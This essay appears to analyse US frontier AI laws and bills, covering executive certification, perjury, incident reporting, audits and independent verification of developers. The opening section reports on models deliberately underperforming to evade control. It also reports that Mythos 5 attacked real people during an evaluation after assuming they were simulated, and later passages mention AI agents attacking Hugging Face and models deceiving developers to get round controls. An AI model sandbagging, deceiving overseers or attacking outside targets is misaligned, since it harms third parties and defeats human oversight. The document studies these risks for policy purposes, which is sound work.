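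These results show how models choose to behave, not whether they have a hazardous capability. Awareness of a test would hide a capability only if the model then tried less hard. AISI found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That finding dates from December 2025, before any of the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. So deliberate underperformance is a reason to trust negative results less, but nobody has shown that it has hidden a weapons capability.

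A bad result is still informative when the model thinks it is in a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

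### Models well behind the frontier

For a weaker model, comparison with one that developers have already studied can be better evidence than another set of tests that the model fails. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable on every automated test than Mythos 5, which had not crossed the threshold either. SB 1047's exemption before training also required lower scores on all the relevant benchmarks, and the Sonnet result shows that a model can meet that condition in practice.

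Comparing a new model with an older one partly gets round the problem of weak test methods. If the evaluators' prompts are poor, they will probably lower both models' scores, and the ranking may still be right. An older model that millions of people have used has also faced more attempts at misuse, by more methods, than any laboratory could arrange. Some misuse goes unnoticed, so a clean public record doesn't show that every attempt failed, but it's still useful evidence.

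Weak models also fail at easier steps that the dangerous task requires. A model that can't interpret a simple laboratory result is unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. An evaluator can test whether a model can interpret such results hundreds of times at little expense.

The size of the gap between the models matters, though. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, so it also relied on a direct judgement that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers. The comparison also requires that the older model lack the ability in question. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, so a slightly lower biology score would not show that another model is below that threshold. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic claimed only that the model's help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons was limited, and it noted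 some uncertainty.

Comparisons between companies are harder. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depend on internal test methods or on settings that the public can't use. A competitor could not easily repeat those tests on its own model and compare the scores.

### Which legal standard could the tests meet?

SB 1047's April 2024 drafts required a developer claiming the exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. No practical amount of testing could meet the literal standard for a capable general-purpose model. If 3,000 attempts to elicit the capability with one method all fail, that method could still succeed 0.1 percent of the time, and the result doesn't cover other methods.

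Some models could meet the June draft's "reasonable assurance" standard, mainly those from companies behind the frontier. A developer could give the assurance for a model much less capable than one that careful testers had found to lack the hazardous ability, as long as the new model had no unusual training in a dangerous field. It could not honestly do so for today's leading models in biology. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would provide the relevant help, and the models since then are much stronger. AISI's results make such an assurance difficult for cyberattacks as well.

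The version of SB 1047 that reached the governor instead required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. Tests can help show that a developer met this standard, even for a frontier model, because it concerns the developer's conduct and doesn't require proof that a capability is absent. A careful developer would test versions of the model that don't refuse requests, give evaluators good tools and enough time, and add safeguards when the results were unclear, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A developer could do all of this and still be wrong about the model, so meeting the standard would not have shown that the model was harmless.

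## What must a developer certify, and who answers for a false statement?

Tests can leave real doubt about what a model can do, so the value of an executive's signature depends on what exactly it covers. Suppose that a company's safety framework promises 300 attempts at a dangerous task, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse. After the release, an executive might sign any of these statements:

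| What the executive certifies | Example | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "The model succeeded in 4 of 300 attempts" | The test records |
| Compliance with the company's own rules | "We ran every test that our framework requires" | The test records, read alongside the framework |
| Safety | "The model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophe" | Perhaps nothing |

The public learns little from a certificate of compliance if the rules are vague, because a company that promised only "appropriate testing" could hardly break its promise. A safety claim is also partly a forecast. If an executive estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and a catastrophe then happens, that doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, let alone dishonest.

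### SB 1047's annual certificate

For most of its time in the legislature, SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to send a certificate of compliance each year to the proposed Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it under penalty of perjury. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an April version of the bill, already included this duty, which remained until August. This certificate was separate from the one a developer needed to claim an exemption.

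The 3 July text from the California Legislature required the annual certificate to cover:

- the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the outcome of the developer's own assessment
- the risk that following the safety and security protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms
- how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests behind the certificate and the contact details of any outsiders the officer had relied on
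- from 2028, the latest audit report

Developers would also have had to submit a certificate within 30 days of first releasing a model. The division would have reviewed the annual certificates and published a summary of its findings.

Under the list, the officer had to describe the danger that remained, rather than swear that the model was safe. But the officer also had to certify compliance with the whole section of the bill, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Certifying compliance therefore implied that the model posed no such risk. The officer vouched for the test results, the company's conduct and a judgement about the future with one signature, all under the same criminal penalty.

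### Could an honest mistake have led to jail?

A letter opposing the California bill, organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator, claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called this "categorically false". His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) argued that perjury requires an intentional lie, so good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model don't count as perjury.

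The law mostly supports Wiener. Under the California Legislature's *California Penal Code Chapter 5. Perjury And Subornation Of Perjury* (2007), a person commits perjury by willfully certifying as true a material matter that he or she knows to be false. The punishment is two, three or four years of imprisonment. The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury* (2025), adds that the person must have intended to certify falsely. Someone who mistakenly believed the statement was true is not guilty.

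Suppose an engineer writes a poor prompt and a test misses a dangerous ability. The engineer, who signed nothing, has not committed perjury, and neither has the technology chief who believes the result and certifies it. The chief does commit perjury if she certifies that her team ran a test she knows they skipped. Even then, a prosecutor could not convict her on one engineer's word alone, because California law requires other evidence that the statement was false.

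Wiener's letter doesn't mention that the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something one does not *know* to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. A technology chief who certified full compliance without asking anyone whether the tests had taken place could therefore have been at legal risk. She could have protected herself by checking and by stating the basis for her conclusion, which the July text required her to describe anyway. An engineer would not have faced this risk for failing to foresee a misuse.

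Chamber of Progress, a trade group, gave a more specific example in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. If an attacker wrote malicious code himself and used a model only to draft a convincing phishing email, the group said, the model's developer "might be investigated for perjury". An investigation is possible in principle, but the email alone would not be evidence of perjury. The developer would have had to certify something about the model that it knew was false.

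The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument in its reply to Wiener. It accepted that his account of perjury was "generally correct" but objected to the kind of statement officers would have to swear to. Estimating the magnitude of possible harms, or the risk that a protocol will fail, involves judgement about which dangers to include and how to describe them. An officer who left out a dire but unlikely outcome might later face a criminal charge.

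A biologist on the staff might email the technology chief to warn that the model could help someone make a pathogen. If the chief reads the email, honestly disagrees and leaves the risk out of the certificate, she is innocent. After an attack, though, a prosecutor could show the email to a jury as proof that she knew the risk was real. She might therefore have to go through a trial to benefit from the law's protection.

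Her safest course would be to mention the warning and explain why she rejected it. If every officer did this with every warning, the certificates would become very long, which was the firm's other objection. It predicted that lawyers would have companies list every conceivable risk. It cited a 2021 accounting study by Impink and colleagues, in which disclosure beyond a certain level was associated with worse decisions by financial analysts. This is a real drawback, but a company that fears a civil lawsuit has much the same reason to list everything as one whose officers fear a perjury charge.

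The firm also complained, incorrectly, that officers would have to certify risks before a product was commercially available. The July text set the first deadline at 30 days after release.

### From certificates to statements

On 15 August 2024 Wiener removed the perjury clause. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would apply instead. He also wrote that the certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General because the Frontier Model Division had been removed too.

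The final text from the California Legislature kept much of the duty. The same senior officer still had to sign the statement and describe the remaining risks and how he or she had verified compliance. The amendment also made the first statement due earlier in some cases. The 30-day period now started when the developer first used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company that used an unreleased model for its own research would have had to submit a statement.

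Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) suggested that dropping perjury might make little difference, because prosecutors rarely charge it and even more rarely win convictions. That is probably right about the number of prosecutions, but even a small chance of prison may make executives careful. A criminal charge falls on the person who signed, while a company can pay a civil penalty out of its revenue. The same round of amendments also limited the bill's main civil penalty to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so a false statement discovered before anyone was in danger would have had few consequences under the bill itself.

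### What later laws require instead

SB 53 requires no annual certificate or executive signature. A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the bill passed, stresses that the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

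To prevent vague protocols, SB 1047 required each one to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to remove precise promises from a framework. The FRONTIER Act's federal minimum requirements could prevent this if the Under Secretary writes them in enough detail.

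Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. In California, a smaller frontier developer must give only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. A system card, which most leading companies publish anyway, can serve as the report. The FRONTIER Act requires similar information in a machine-readable format. It lets a developer delay publication when it deploys a model confidentially for security reasons, provided the Under Secretary gets the report on time.

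SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act both prohibit false statements instead of requiring a sworn certificate. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. To answer opponents' concerns, legislators added an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The House text has the same exception for transparency reports, but it prohibits only knowing inaccuracies and false impressions in them. It separately penalises false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer sends the government after each assessment by its verification organisation. Those two rules don't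 expressly require knowledge and have no good-faith exception.

A manager might see a contract for a month of outside testing and assume the testers did the work, so that the company's transparency report describes testing that never happened. The company could be liable under California's SB 53, since it was arguably unreasonable not to check. It would not be liable under the federal rule for transparency reports, because it didn't know the statement was false. SB 53's rule is therefore stricter than perjury in one respect, since it covers carelessness, but it imposes a civil penalty on the company rather than prison on an officer.

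The California ban also covers more kinds of statement. The committee describes it as not limited to official documents, so it could apply to a press release about a model's safety. The federal bill's rules on false statements don't directly cover the published framework or the confidential reports on incidents and internal use that developers send to the government. A separate federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a federal agency, which would cover the confidential reports but not a framework on a company's website.

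The reports on internal use matter because a developer may run a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Under SB 53, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. The federal bill has the same three-month default but requires the Under Secretary to agree to any other schedule. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the assessments public. Because the assessments aren't public, outsiders can't compare them with the company's observed behaviour, so a false summary could go unnoticed unless an employee reported it.

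The FRONTIER Act adds a registration duty. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The statement lists the company's names, offices, contacts and major owners. For a private company, the major owners are everyone who holds at least 5 percent or held that much in the past five years. The developer renews the statement each year and pays a fee. New York's amended RAISE Act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

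To register, a developer only has to file and pay. Nobody has to approve the model, so registration is not a licence. Officials use the filing to know whom to call in an emergency and who owns the company. These are plain facts, so a false answer is easy to prove, but even an accurate filing doesn't show whether the company's models are dangerous.

Neither SB 53 nor the reporting rules in the federal FRONTIER Act require an executive to personally certify the company's safety claims. Under the federal bill, two outsiders sign, the lead auditor and the official in charge at the verification organisation. The developer, as a company, answers for its own statements.

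### When a developer must report an incident

Incident reports differ from the other duties because their deadlines run from an event. How a bill defines an incident can matter more than the deadline, although deadlines get most of the attention.

| Event | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt | 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | No report required | 72 hours |
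| The developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt | 72 hours, on the same condition | No report required | 72 hours |
| Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, and this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition | 15 days | 72 hours |
| An incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

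SB 53 covers theft of the weights and loss of control only when they result in death or injury. Its drafters narrowed the definition late, again to address opposition. The narrower definition excludes the near misses that are most useful for early warning. If an AI agent attacked another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody was physically hurt, the attack would not count as a loss of control. It could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

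California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, while the federal 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time under the federal bill by investigating until it is certain. Early reports will sometimes be wrong as a result, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let developers amend them. The 24-hour report under the federal bill goes to a law enforcement agency, and California also accepts another appropriate authority, such as a public safety agency.

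### What accounting and cybersecurity certificates have achieved

Andreessen Horowitz said it knew of no case in which software developers had to certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury. Executives in other fields do sign comparable statements. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was willful.

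Company accounts contain forecasts as well, such as how many borrowers will fail to repay a bank, so executives do sometimes certify judgements under threat of a criminal penalty. But accountants have detailed common standards for such estimates, and AI developers have nothing comparable for estimating the risk of a biological attack. The phrase "based on my knowledge" also gives the signer a protection that SB 1047 did not expressly provide.

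Research on the effects of certification is mixed. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant market reaction to whether executives certified. Hirtle (2006) looked only at banks, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to judge, and found that their share prices rose when executives certified. If that difference is real, certification is more valuable where outsiders can see less, which would favour using it for frontier AI. But share prices reflect what investors believe, so these results don't show whether the accounts were true.

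Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to improve their reported profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. The Act changed many things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of requiring executives to certify financial reports. Still, the pattern suggests a risk for AI laws. A developer that must certify its test results might choose easier tests rather than falsify the results.

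Convictions have been hard to win even after large frauds. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. His acquittal supports the view that criminal penalties for false certificates would rarely have put AI executives in prison.

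New York's cybersecurity rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms offer a closer model, because they cover security practices rather than financial statements. Each April, a firm must either certify to the Department of Financial Services that it materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgment identifies the requirements the firm missed and gives a timetable for meeting them. Since a 2023 amendment, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign the filing.

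Letting officers admit a failure is valuable. SB 1047's form was written for companies that had complied, so an officer whose company had missed one promised test could not complete it honestly without further guidance from the state. A frontier law could let the officer list each departure from the framework and the reason for it, with a penalty for hiding one.

Comparing firms that sign with similar firms that don't would be difficult, because the duty applies to nearly every firm the department licenses, but enforcement gives some idea of how the certificates work. The department found that Carnival, a cruise company that held state licences to sell insurance, had wrongly certified compliance for three years when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The department could prove this because the rules named a specific safeguard. But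 it investigated only after hackers broke into Carnival's systems, and until then the false certificates looked the same as true ones.

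## Who checks the developer's claims?

Carnival's false certificates went unnoticed for three years, though an outside auditor who examined its login system would probably have found the missing safeguard. Legislators have tried to require outside checks of frontier developers since 2024. Only Illinois has enacted such a requirement, and its audits don't start until 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which gives some early evidence of what these checks can achieve.

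### From SB 1047 to Illinois

The early June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required the proposed Frontier Model Division to set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) made audits mandatory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. A private firm could therefore have delayed a release by withholding the certificate.

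The bill's final text replaced the certificate with a mandatory annual audit, starting in January 2026. The audit would still have been broad, because it covered the developer's main duties under the bill, including taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Judging whether a company took reasonable care is hard without also judging whether its safety rules were good enough.

California's SB 53 doesn't require audits, because legislators removed that requirement in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. A large developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess its models, but it can decide how much to use them. New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't require audits either. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes Illinois as the first state to require audits of frontier developers.

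SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The governor signed it in July. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large frontier developer must hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The requirement to have a safety framework also takes effect on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will be checking compliance with rules that have only just become binding. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports could take a long time to appear.

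The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. The separate section on incident reports is outside the audit. In the report, the auditor must:

- describe whether the developer "substantially complied", and explain any material deviations
- assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority
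- disclose the methods used, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- sign to certify the results

Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but they don't need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

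The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, without redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get only the redacted version, even on request. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, but it doesn't require a developer to hand one over. If the Attorney General suspected that a redaction hid a violation, she would probably need another legal power to see the full text.

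### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

The U.S. House of Representatives received the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill's compliance audit closely follows the Illinois wording but covers only the developer's own framework. The federal auditor gets better access than the Illinois auditor, with a right to interview staff and examine systems as well as documents.

The bill adds a second check for very large developers, carried out by an independent verification organisation (IVO). This check also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

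| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large developers | Large developers | Very large developers |
| What the outsider judges | Compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and reports | Compliance with the company's own framework | Whether the company's rules and safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
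| Earliest start | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence for an IVO with room for clients |
| Licence needed | No | No | Yes |

To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. If no applicant met these conditions, very large developers would never have to hire an IVO. Even if Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first licence followed a year later, these developers would have until March 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that September.

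A developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it.

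The IVO's lead partner signs a certificate that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations. This is easier to promise than what SB 1047 once asked of executives, because the partner vouches for the work rather than the model's safety. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting anything material, but its section on verification sets fines only for developers. An IVO that lied would mainly risk losing its licence and being prosecuted under the general law on false statements to federal agencies.

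The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or relies on obsolete methods. She must also do so if a model the IVO verified turns out to have lacked acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

That rule gives IVOs a strong reason to look for problems. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, much as a perjury clause might have encouraged executives to do. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

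If an IVO finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The IVO itself can't stop the model. For less urgent failings, the developer has to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to adopt them. The Under Secretary's regulations could add that requirement, since they have to cover when corrective action is mandatory.

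### When do benefits outweigh catastrophic risk?

An IVO assesses whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If an IVO simply compared averages, the condition would be:

anticipated benefits > probability of a catastrophe × damage it would do

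Suppose a model is likely to bring $30 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage equals the expected benefits when the probability of catastrophe is 0.6 percent, so a model with a 0.5 percent (1 in 200) chance of causing it would pass. Many people would find that risk unacceptable. The bill prescribes no formula, so an IVO could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but the definition doesn't require it to.

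The definition also compares a model's total expected damage with its total benefits. In this example, a $1 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected damage from $25 billion to $12.5 billion, but the model meets the standard without it. A better rule would compare the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it would prevent. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and it does not specify whose benefits count.

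### Passing one check and failing the other

Suppose a very large developer commits in its framework to testing the version of its model that the public will get, by having it make 100 attempts to break into a simulated company network. The framework requires extra safeguards if more than 10 attempts succeed. The developer runs all 100. The model refuses 80 times, and 9 of the other 20 attempts succeed. The developer releases the model without extra safeguards.

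The compliance auditor compares the records with the framework. The developer passes because it ran every test it had promised and 9 successes are below its limit.

The IVO sees in the same records that the model succeeded in almost half of the attempts it didn't refuse, so a version without refusals would probably far exceed the limit. It reports that the framework is inadequate and recommends testing such a version and monitoring customers more closely.

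If the developer receives the IVO's report on 1 March, it has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the developer has promised only to "consider" new tests, the Under Secretary will know that the IVO thinks this is insufficient.

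A developer can also pass a compliance audit after relaxing its rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts in its report that its models may give significant help but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. The change may be reasonable, since "significantly help" is vague. A compliance auditor would have to apply whichever version was in force, while an IVO could judge whether the new one was strict enough.

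The opposite result is also possible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. An auditor who shared that view would have had to check whether Anthropic had done everything its rules required at that threshold, even if an IVO accepted the level of risk.

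### Can an auditor be independent of its client?

Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, developers would choose their own outside auditors. A ban on fees that depend on the result prevents developers from paying more for a favorable one, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

A field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is a serious problem. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories that normally did this. Their auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of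 their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act uses random assignment or central payment, although both would be easy to add. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and an IVO could lose its licence for poor work, whereas Illinois does not license auditors.

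Anthropic's agreement with METR avoids part of the payment problem. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR took no payment for its first assessment under this arrangement, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions.

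OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These agreements are only weeks old, so most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic.

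Money is only one source of bias. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No" a month before Anthropic's announcement. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

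A law could fix the last of these problems by giving evaluators a right of access, but friendships would be harder to legislate about. Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest but bans only financial ones. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of independence from the AI industry could go further, depending on the regulations, though a very strict rule might exclude many of the people who understand these models best. METR showed that it is willing to disagree with its host in public when it said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold. This was a fairly mild test of METR's independence, because it agreed that the risk was low.

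### Are there enough evaluators, and what standards would they use?

METR's assessment gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to check a developer's claims. Bot Mutiny estimates that the team's work, including about fifteen interviews, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Nearly all of that time went into one subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

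If six very large developers each needed two assessments like this a year, the work would take about 330 person-weeks, or seven people working full time. An IVO would also have to cover weapons, cyberattacks, security and governance. Assessing all five subjects at the same depth would take about 36 people, possibly fewer because repeat assessments should go faster. Training that many people by 2029 looks feasible, but the developers want to hire the same experts and can usually pay them more.

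The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for a shortage. An IVO may subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, so a large audit firm could hire biosecurity experts. Anthropic already uses both a consultancy, Accenture, and a biosecurity group, SecureBio, as evaluators. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of IVOs and whether they could meet demand.

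The lack of standards may be harder to overcome. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are none written for frontier AI safety. This matters less for a compliance audit, where the auditor mainly compares a company's records with its promises. An IVO must make much harder judgements, and each applicant for IVO status proposes its own methods. A developer could choose the IVO with the easiest tests, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements were detailed enough to prevent this.

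METR's estimates varied widely with the method used. Its central estimate was that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Two competent IVOs assessing the same company could therefore disagree about whether the rate of progress had barely changed or nearly tripled. Requiring IVOs to report such ranges would help the Under Secretary judge how firm their conclusions were.

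### How much can outsiders see?

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that the danger also depends on a company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which nobody can assess from the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is sound. The argument supports the FRONTIER Act's provisions that give IVOs access to staff and systems and have them assess internal use.

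Even when an evaluator has good access, others may be unable to check its results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which ones relied on redacted material. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position.

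An earlier METR report shows that redactions don't have to be so extensive. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The October assessment, however, concerned how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, which is probably a more sensitive subject for a company with close competitors.

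Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full October report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

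The FRONTIER Act would settle part of this dispute the way Byrne suggests. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see an IVO's full report and supporting materials on request. The public would get a redacted version with a reason for each omission. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days. The bill is less clear about the annual compliance audit. One clause gives the government only a redacted report, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which seems to include the audit.

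## Which harms count, and when can a model be stopped?

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act only if the possible harm were large enough to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The other frontier bills have similar definitions, and small differences in wording can determine whether a law covers an attack.

### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

| Measure | Term | Deaths or injuries | Damage | What the model must do |
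|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (mass casualties only); attack critical infrastructure or give precise instructions for it; commit crimes with limited human oversight; or cause other harm of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act as passed | Critical harm | At least 100 people | At least $1 billion | Enable one of the same weapons, or commit crimes with no meaningful human intervention |
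| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people in a single incident | Over $1 billion in a single incident | Give expert-level help with one of the same weapons; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control |
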